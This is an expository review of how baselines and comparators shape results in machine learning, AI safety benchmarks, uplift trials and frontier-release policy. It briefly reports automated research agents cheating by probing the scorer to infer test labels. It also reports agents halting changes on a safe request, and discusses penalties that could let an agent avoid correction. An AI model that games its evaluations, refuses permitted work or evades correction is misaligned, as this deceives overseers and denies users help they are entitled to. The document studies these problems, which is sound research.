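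Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that prediction errors are worst for the future-tasks method, which has to simulate the world without the agent from the beginning. Stepwise methods restart from the previous step, so errors have less time to build up. Although they offer no experiments, their argument is a practical reason to prefer stepwise inaction despite the door problem. They also object that none of the three methods distinguishes good large effects from bad ones. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, penalising a chemical plant for the mass of its waste may favour a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and adjusting β does not solve this.

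### Uses in 2025 and 2026

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave, but penalises only harmful changes. By Turner and colleagues' argument about shutdown, that choice would leave an agent free to avoid correction. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, reuse the form of the attainable-utility penalty with a designated baseline action, and their guarantee depends on that action being safe.

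According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly considered the side effects of language-model agents when testing finished systems, and less often in training. One tool for such testing is the severity scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades an action partly by whether the environment offers a way to restore the previous state. An agent can undo a draft email by discarding it, but nothing can undo a deletion in a store that keeps no earlier versions.

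The weight β remains hard to set. Designers often start with a high value and lower it until the agent does its task, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In the Game of Life worlds, agents with a high enough weight stopped moving. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), some language-model agents also stopped making changes after receiving a scoring penalty and repeated feedback about harm, in one case even though the original request was safe. Others kept helping but chose safer methods, such as granting narrower permissions.

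## Weak and mismatched comparators in benchmark results

A side-effect penalty compares the world with one in which the agent did nothing. Most benchmark results instead compare a new method with a rival method, another model or a group of people, known as the comparator. The researchers who propose the method usually choose the comparator too, and a slow or badly tuned rival makes their method look better, whether or not they intend it. The best-documented case comes from fluid dynamics.

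### Neural networks against standard flow solvers

Detailed flow simulations are slow, so many researchers train neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every article, up to April 2023, that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. They examined 358 candidates and kept 82. Researchers claimed to beat the standard method in 76 of these, reported doing worse in four, and reported similar or mixed results in two.

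McGreivy and Hakim checked the 76 claims against two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Many researchers broke this rule by comparing their network with the highly accurate solver that had produced its training data. A standard solver also runs faster on a coarser grid, but less accurately. Suppose the solver takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.1%, and 1 second on a coarse grid to reach 5%. A network that reaches 5% in half a second is 200 times as fast as the accurate solver, but only twice as fast as the solver with the same error.

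The second rule is to use an efficient method for the equation being solved, because the best methods can be orders of magnitude faster than others. In 60 of the 76 articles (79%), the comparison broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful and 14 passed. McGreivy and Hakim passed an article when they were unsure, so 79% is a conservative estimate, but they made all the judgements themselves, and specialists can disagree about which method is efficient. The articles that passed tended to report smaller gains.

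They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. Five of them show the range of outcomes:

| Problem | Reported result | Result against a stronger solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incompressible flow, two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Incompressible flow, two dimensions (another network) | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Advection, one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
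| Burgers' equation, one dimension | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The standard method won in seven of the ten cases. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles about one- and two-dimensional problems in simple shapes, where standard methods are especially strong, so the proportion may differ in the other 66 articles.

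Their evidence of reporting bias is more mixed. In a random sample of articles on solving such equations with machine learning, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both and none mentioned only negative ones.

McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 articles about physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy an equation directly and which specialists know are slower than standard solvers. Only five of these abstracts gave the speed relative to a standard solver, compared with 61 of the 76 in the main group. They infer that researchers highlight speed when it is favourable and otherwise leave it out. But the main group included only articles that compared speeds, so the count misses any fast network whose developers did not mention speed. Seven of the 60 articles gave the speed in the text, and five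 of those seven put it in the abstract, close to the 80% in the main group. The other 53 articles are still good evidence that readers rarely learn about slow results.

### Replies and later checks

Johannes Brandstetter, a co-author of one of the ten studies that McGreivy and Hakim repeated, replied in the same journal. His reply, *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), accepts that fair comparisons are a challenge and calls for stronger benchmark problems. A later review, *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026), treats the 79% figure as a warning to its own field. It attributes weak comparators partly to researchers from outside fluid dynamics, who may not know the fastest numerical methods.

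Even a fair speed-up leaves out the cost of producing training data and training the network, much as the drag reduction R leaves out the actuation cost. McGreivy and Hakim therefore recommend reporting how many times someone must use the network before it saves anything. If B is the cost of data and training, c_s the cost of a standard solution of equal accuracy and c_n the cost of running the network once, the break-even number is

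N = B/(c_s − c_n)

*Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2026) calculates the break-even number for eight networks. It could reach hundreds of thousands of runs on simple test problems, but was typically a few thousand for flow past several obstacles. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a break-even number above 30,000 for slow flow through a porous material, at errors below 1%. It also re-examines the main application in the original paper on the Fourier neural operator, a widely used network. Counting the whole process reduces the network's speed-up from 440-fold per run to about 1.5-fold.

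The two studies seem to disagree about how the break-even number changes as problems become harder. Zhang and colleagues found that it fell, which makes them more optimistic than McGreivy and Hakim. In Huang and colleagues' test, refining the grid from 64 × 64 to 512 × 512 points raised it from about 30,000 to 900,000.

The difference comes from the standard solver. In the porous-material problem, the network's error depended on its training data and not on the grid, so a finer grid made the network take more compute to run while a coarse solution from the standard solver still matched its accuracy. For flow past obstacles, the standard solver quickly loses accuracy on a coarser grid, so it needs a lot of compute to match the network. A fine grid therefore gives the network an advantage only if the problem requires one. The networks also made larger errors on the harder problems, so a low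 break-even number helps only users who can accept those errors.

The choice of test problems can also affect which method looks better. Huang and colleagues compared published results for the Fourier neural operator and an older design, the U-Net. The Fourier neural operator outperformed the U-Net on every task in one benchmark collection, 43% of the tasks in a second and 20% in a third.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

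Alignment researchers have had similar problems with sparse autoencoders. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as baseball or a syntax error. For several years they judged autoencoders mainly by how accurately the activations were rebuilt, and seldom compared them with other tools for the same job.

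In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on autoencoder features with probes trained directly on a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property of the text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, from a model's activations. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no tasks and used five standard methods to train probes directly on the activations.

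Trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test score would have favoured them unfairly. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imitated a practitioner who picks the best method for each task on validation data and then applies it to fresh test data. They measured how much this practitioner gained by having autoencoder probes as an extra option. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. (An extra option can do harm because the method that looks best on validation data sometimes does worse on the test.)

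Autoencoders were expected to help more under difficult conditions, but they gave no gain on average when examples were few or when one answer was rare. With randomly wrong labels, they also showed no benefit in a direct comparison with logistic regression, the simplest standard method. When the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, autoencoder probes often did worse.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for concept detection and steering on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. Detection means identifying a concept in a text, and steering means changing the model's activations so that its answers include the concept. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept,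 following the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was their harmonic mean.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its automatic label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
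| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

The last three rows show how much the results depend on the labels. The concepts in *AxBench* came from descriptions that a language model wrote for the autoencoders' features, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the weak result. Using labelled examples to find the right feature removed most of the gap in detection, but the autoencoder still only matched counting words, and steering did not improve.

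Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer a partial rebuttal. They labelled features by matching them with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the best matches. With these features, autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' tests, but not as well as prompting.

That comparison with LoRA is also mismatched, because the LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' concepts, not from the new ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the simpler labels may be easier for the model to understand. LoRA might have scored higher on them too, for the same reason. Their result is good evidence that better labels help autoencoders, but weaker evidence that autoencoders have caught up with LoRA.

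One objection to prompting as a comparator is that developers trained the model to follow prompts. This doesn't matter to someone who wants a model to talk about baseball, since a prompt works and takes almost no effort. The objection carries more weight for a researcher who wants to know what a feature does inside the model, because steering with the feature tests whether it causes the behaviour its label describes, and a prompt cannot test that.

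Autoencoders also find features without anyone naming a concept first, whereas most of the rival methods need examples of the concept. For example, a researcher can train a probe for deception only if they already suspect it. Neither set of tests measured this kind of discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues did try using autoencoders to find mislabelled data and misleading patterns in datasets. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simpler methods gave similar results.

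### Loss recovered

The usual score for how well an autoencoder rebuilds activations uses a very weak reference. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the loss again. They then calculate

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt)/(L_zero − L_intact)

where L_intact is the loss of the unmodified model, L_rebuilt is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss when every activation at that layer becomes zero. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%. The formula has the same form as the share-of-possible-reduction score for drag.

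Researchers often test autoencoders on the residual stream, the running total that passes information from each layer to the next. Setting the stream to zero deletes everything the model has worked out about the text so far. Suppose this raises the loss from 2 to 12, about as bad as guessing at random among 160,000 tokens. If replacing the stream with an autoencoder's reconstruction gives a loss of 2.5, the autoencoder has recovered 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95%. But a much smaller language model with a loss of 3 would score 90% on the same scale. With that model as the baseline instead of the zeros, the autoencoder would score 50%.

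In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4. But with the autoencoder in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The second figure is more informative about how much ability the model lost, but it can sound worse than it is. Loss falls slowly as computing power grows, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in computing power.

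The weak reference does not change the ranking of autoencoders that rebuild the same layer of the same model, because they share the same L_zero. It can distort rankings across layers or models, where L_zero differs. Suppose zeros at another layer raise the loss only to 5, and an autoencoder there gives a loss of 2.3. It scores 90%, below the first autoencoder's 95%, although it increases the model's loss by less.

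Loss recovered is still used. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the version with zeros as its main check on whether the model still works. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests, includes the measure and treats good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. Its other tests also need checking. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited them by repeating them with new random seeds and by using artificial autoencoders whose true quality was known, and advises researchers to stop using two of them.

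### Performance gap recovered

A similar fraction is common in research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a substitute problem in which a weak model supervises a strong one. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, and called its performance the ceiling. The score is

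performance gap recovered = (student − weak)/(ceiling − weak)

where the student is the large model trained on the weak model's labels. If the weak model scores 60, the student 76 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered 16 of 20 points, or 80%. With a ceiling of 90 it has recovered 16 of 30 points, or 53%, although the student is no worse. A researcher who trains the ceiling model carelessly therefore gets a higher score for the student.

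When Burns and colleagues used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. A training method that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. No method worked well on every task, and results were especially poor for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

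Using the strong model's own ceiling makes sense for this question because the aim is to draw out abilities the model already has. But measuring that ceiling requires correct labels, which nobody would have for tasks that people cannot judge. Developers can therefore use the score to develop methods on substitute problems, but not to measure how well a method worked on a system beyond human supervision.

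*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same formula. The most prominent recent use is in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to develop better training methods for a task about which chatbot answers people prefer. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the best method recovered 97% of the gap. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 23%.

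If the weak model scored 60 and the ceiling were 80, these figures would mean scores of 79.4 and 64.6. If the gap were 2 points instead of 20, they would mean scores of 61.9 and 60.5, a difference that chance could easily produce. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose models with a substantial gap, which makes the figures less noisy.

The human comparator is weaker than it sounds, because the people tuned published methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test data. Some found ways to cheat, such as changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose to work out the correct label.

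Tests on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which summarises the same project, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, still twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse than its weak teacher on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They tried only one simple version, so this does not show that the approach fails at scale, but it does show that the 97% result does not automatically carry over.

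In August 2026 Anthropic used a similar fraction to measure how well known faults in models were fixed, with a perfect score as the ceiling. Automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. A perfect score is easier to check than a trained ceiling, because nobody can lower it by training a model badly. It is also stricter, and the student that scored 76 in the example above would have closed 16 of 40 points, or 40%. Percentages from the two kinds of study therefore should not be ranked together.

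### AI judges with a fixed reference model

Many chatbot benchmarks have no correct answers to check against, so a language model often acts as judge. It compares an answer from the model under test with one from a fixed reference model and picks the better one. The tested model's score is the share of comparisons it wins.

Ranking models by having a judge compare each one with the same reference works well if the judge's choices are transitive: if it picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges break this rule on individual questions, and that these violations add up until the models' overall ranking depends on the choice of reference.

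Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If C is the reference, B wins and A loses, so B ranks higher, even though the judge picks A when comparing the two directly. If the reference were instead D, which loses to A and beats B, A would rank higher. No consistent set of scores could reproduce this judge's choices, unlike in the earlier example of the steady and variable writing styles.

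Part of the cause is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. For stronger judges, showing each pair in both orders reduced the problem more than randomising the order did. The study also recommends dropping the fixed reference and comparing every model with every other. Each model then gets one strength score based on all its wins and losses, calculated with a standard statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting ranking agreed better with human judgements than the fixed-reference ranking did.

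With 20 models, a full tournament needs 190 comparisons per question, while a fixed reference from outside the group needs only 20. The study therefore proposes a tournament that pairs models selectively, which needs fewer comparisons and gives nearly the same results. Tournament results still depend partly on the choice of comparators, because the other entrants serve as the reference. If models A and B are almost level, adding a model that beats A and loses to B can reverse their order. But each opponent counts for only part of the score, so a single odd pairing distorts the result less than it would with one fixed reference.

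### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Comparing a new model with an older one can also mislead, because the two usually differ in general capability as well as in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) analysed dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, the practice named in the title.

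A comparison at equal capability changes the result. Suppose that across many models, the typical safety score is

34 + 0.6 × capability score

An old model with a capability score of 60 would typically score 70 on safety, and a new one with a capability score of 80 would typically score 82. If both models get these safety scores, the new one scores 12 points higher than the old one but no higher than a typical model of the same capability. A third model with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 76 scores lower on safety than the new one, but 6 points higher than its capability predicts. Holding the temperature ratio fixed in the simulations of fast gas flow was a similar correction.

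The raw score is still the right one for some purposes, such as choosing between two models. If a more capable model gives fewer false medical answers, its users are safer whatever the cause. The adjusted score is better for judging whether a particular piece of safety research achieved anything, or whether a problem is likely to shrink without special effort as models improve.

Subtracting the capability trend can also hide some of the effect of safety work, because developers may put more of that work into their most capable models. The trend also depends on which models the analysis includes. A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have one. A useful safety benchmark has to predict some harm that matters, and correlation with capability does not test this.

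Comparing a modified model with its original version avoids some of these difficulties, because the two start with the same ability. Anthropic's August 2026 study did this for ten faults. In each case the automated researchers found a method that improved safety scores without lowering capability scores, and the best methods also worked on safety tests not used during development. This is good evidence that at least some safety benchmarks can detect improvements that do not come from greater ability.

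*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) measured capability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method could have damaged some other skill unnoticed. The paper also supports part of the argument in *Safetywashing*. The benchmarks in the first paper had to be selected again for each model because the tasks become easier as models become more capable. If a developer gave the same unselected tasks to two generations of models, the newer one could score higher without any more safety work.

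## Baselines for dangerous capabilities and for safeguards

When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, it compared the model's hacking ability with several baselines. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's supervision. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test, which requires a model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The other scores come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

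| Baseline | Its score | K3.1 Pro compared with it | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model trained without the removal | 90.5% | −9.5 points | How much did the removal reduce hacking ability? |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | +47.7 points | How much better at hacking is Moonshot's open model than before? |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | −4.7 points | Is it better at hacking than a rival open model? |

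The comparison with the unfiltered version is the best evidence of the removal's effect, because the two versions are otherwise similar. Without the removal, the model would have gained 57.2 points over K3. The released model gained 47.7, about five sixths as much. The same result sounds more impressive as a failure rate, because the removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

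The comparison with K3 combines the removal with a much larger change. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, the stage in which a model practises tasks after its initial training. The 47.7 points therefore do not measure the effect of any one decision, but they are still the right figure for judging how much more dangerous Moonshot's open models have become.

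Moonshot justified the release with a fourth baseline. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, quotes Moonshot's aim not to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Maier reports that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But the developer of a closed model can monitor its users and cut off their access, which nobody can do once a model is on an attacker's own computer. An attacker might therefore prefer a weaker open model.

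British and American government testers had already found K3 far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking but ahead of the other open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Uplift trials

The hacking test measures what a model can do by itself. An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than a control group does without it, and the baseline is the set of tools the control group may use. Researchers usually assign participants to the groups at random, give both groups the same task and time, and have graders judge the results without knowing who used AI.

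Uplift can be measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose an AI system raises the success rate from 1% to 4% on a hard task and from 50% to 80% on an easy one. The difference is larger on the easy task (30 percentage points, compared with 3), but the ratio is larger on the hard one (4, compared with 1.6). If half the control group succeeds, no AI system can more than double the success rate.

The difference in success rates is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. The ratio shows how much an existing estimate of the threat should grow. Readers can work out both if the researchers report the control group's success rate.

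Such trials are expensive, and few developers run them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which surveyed seven developers in July 2025, listed a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other participants also used Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors.

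In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial with its Claude Mythos Preview model, in which biologists with PhD-level training planned a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any of which would have made the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these errors, significantly fewer than the six in the internet-only control group. Ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6.

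The Mythos group averaged 4.3 critical errors, 35% fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. But Anthropic had decided in advance that only an average below 1.8 would be notable, and the Mythos average was more than twice that. The comparison between groups shows clear progress between models, even though the plans would still have failed by the fixed threshold.

Comparisons between trials are less reliable. An earlier group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, one fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. But the earlier group could spread its 16 working hours over four days instead of three, and with about ten people in each group, chance could also explain the difference.

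Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 errors over five runs, slightly fewer than the people who used it. A trial that compares only people who have AI with people who don't can miss this. If the model does better alone, a malicious user could let it do the work.

### A laboratory trial of novices

A written plan still leaves much to do before an experiment succeeds. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience spend up to eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best available in mid-2025 and had no safety classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests).

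| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 points | 1.25 |

The first row was the main outcome that Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance. It rests on four successes in the AI group and five in the control group. Two more successes in the AI group would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, so the negative sign means very little. They had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

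Pooling all the tasks gave a ratio of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The evidence fits a modest benefit better than a large one, but does not rule out a slight disadvantage.

The gap was much wider on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two ratios describe different tasks, and a ratio of 4.16 was impossible in the cell-culture task because 55.3% of the control group succeeded, which limited the ratio to about 1.8.

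The internet was also a strong baseline for practical work. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Written advice may add little for people who can already watch an expert at work, but much more for people solving a problem on a screen.

None of this shows how much a current model would help, because AI models have improved greatly since mid-2025. By August 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its Claude Fable 5 model could give significant uplift to someone trying to develop a biological weapon. Anthropic has also changed the baseline in its assessments. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so it now concentrates on whether a model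 can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. A finding of "no significant uplift" for experts would not mean that the model can't help novices.

### Control groups that already use AI

Search engines now answer many questions with AI-generated summaries, so a control group with "internet access" may be using AI unless the researchers prevent it. Hong and colleagues blocked both the summaries and the AI companies' websites. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use of AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

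Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task using an internet without AI, 25% using ordinary search that includes AI summaries, and 30% using a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the AI-free internet and 5 over ordinary search. The 20-point uplift measures how much AI has changed what people can do, while the 5-point uplift measures what releasing this model would change, provided that the AI in search stays available.

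If researchers always give the control group current search tools, measured uplift may shrink as those tools improve, even while people become more able to cause harm. Anthropic's April 2026 report avoids this by defining uplift relative to the tools available in 2023. That baseline becomes harder to reproduce each year, because blocking AI websites does not remove AI-written pages from the rest of the internet or erase what participants have already learned from AI. In the laboratory trial, both groups received four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment.

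People may also refuse to join a control group. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it measured whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. The programmers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. In the first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

METR began a second study in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers who had also taken part in the first study, and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

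For example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, an average saving of 38%. If the programmer submits only the first six to the study, because doing the others by hand would be miserable, the measured saving is 10%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the submitted tasks.

METR therefore considers its new estimates a probable lower bound and is redesigning the study. One option is a shorter, more intensive experiment with higher pay, so that fewer people avoid the AI-free condition. Another is to give everyone fixed tasks, which prevents programmers from choosing their own but makes the work less like what they usually do. METR could also assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would reduce the selection of tasks but give committed AI users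 an even stronger reason not to take part.

Biology trials could face the same difficulty. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment, which would have ruled out people unwilling to work without AI. As AI use spreads, those people may include its most skilled users.

### Five small steps

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools or rival models. Many arguments about open-weight releases depend on marginal risk. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits.

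This baseline is weak because it changes with each release. Suppose a regulator scores the risk of each model and permits any release that scores at most 6 points higher than the model before it.

| Release | Risk score | Rise since previous release | Total rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 20 | – | – |
| First | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| Third | 35 | 5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 40 | 5 | 20 |
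| Fifth | 45 | 5 | 25 |

All five releases pass, although the last is 25 points riskier than the starting point. If the regulator applied the same 6-point limit to the increase from the starting point, the second release would fail.

Rival developers can together have the same effect even if none of them takes all five steps. If each company compares its new model with a rival's latest one, every release raises the baseline for the next. Moonshot aims to stay behind the best closed models, which allows it to release a more capable open model each time the best closed models improve. Measurement error adds to the problem, because a test accurate only to within 5 points could miss each step.

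A fixed baseline prevents this drift and lets outsiders check whether a developer has kept its commitments. However, if several freely available models already exceed the limit it sets, holding a more cautious company to that limit may do little for safety. That company may also lose customers and influence to less careful rivals.

Anthropic's rules have moved towards the rival-based approach. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that older versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put required protections in place in time. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February. According to GovAI, the company now argues that some old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which would itself be bad for safety. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling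 Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The change provoked a dispute about what the company had promised. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, points out that earlier policies already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter replied that the old text read as an unconditional policy and that making it conditional was a massive change. The warning weakens any accusation of a broken promise, but a limit that a developer may revise when rivals ignore it assures outsiders much less than a fixed limit would.

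The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This last condition is again a marginal test, because it considers only the risk that the adjustment adds to a level the rival's release may already have raised.

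The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, limits the drift in another way. It excuses developers from some outside testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code was published or have undergone the full risk assessment, including outside testing. A model excused from this testing cannot become the next reference, so a developer cannot release a long series of slightly changed, lightly tested models, each judged against the one before. Older models that qualify by date are a weaker starting point, although the code also requires that there be no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

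### A wait before stronger models

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a legal waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successor (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

Any such law has to specify what a model must be stronger than. If each model is compared with the developer's previous one, the developer could avoid the wait by making several small improvements, as in the table above. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait would solve this, because small improvements would add up until they triggered the next wait. Comparing it with the best model from any company would let a developer that is behind catch up without waiting, which might be good for competition but would put more companies close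 to the frontier.

Lifland (2026), one of the critics who want more than a delay, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland expects this to need an international agreement. If negotiations failed, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, which is also a baseline set by a rival. A binding agreement would reduce the conflict between fixed limits and baselines set by rivals, because a company that kept to a fixed limit would no longer fall behind competitors that ignored it.

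Until then, marginal and fixed baselines are useful for different decisions. A marginal comparison helps a developer decide whether withholding one model would prevent any harm. Governments also need to know how far the total risk has risen since a fixed date, because the total determines how much protection society needs. A developer could use the same tests to report both figures for every release, with little extra work.

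### What a safeguard costs

A safeguard refuses some harmless requests, uses extra computing power, and can make the model's answers to other requests less useful. A score that counts only blocked harm leaves out these drawbacks, much as the drag reduction R leaves out the power used for actuation.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful.

| Policy | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests refused |
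| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 9,990 |
| Use a selective classifier | 9 of 10 | 100 of 9,990 |
| Refuse everything | 10 of 10 | 9,990 of 9,990 |

If only the middle column counts, refusing everything is the best policy. Training on that score would push a model towards that policy, and a company might move towards it too if its safety team never saw users' complaints.

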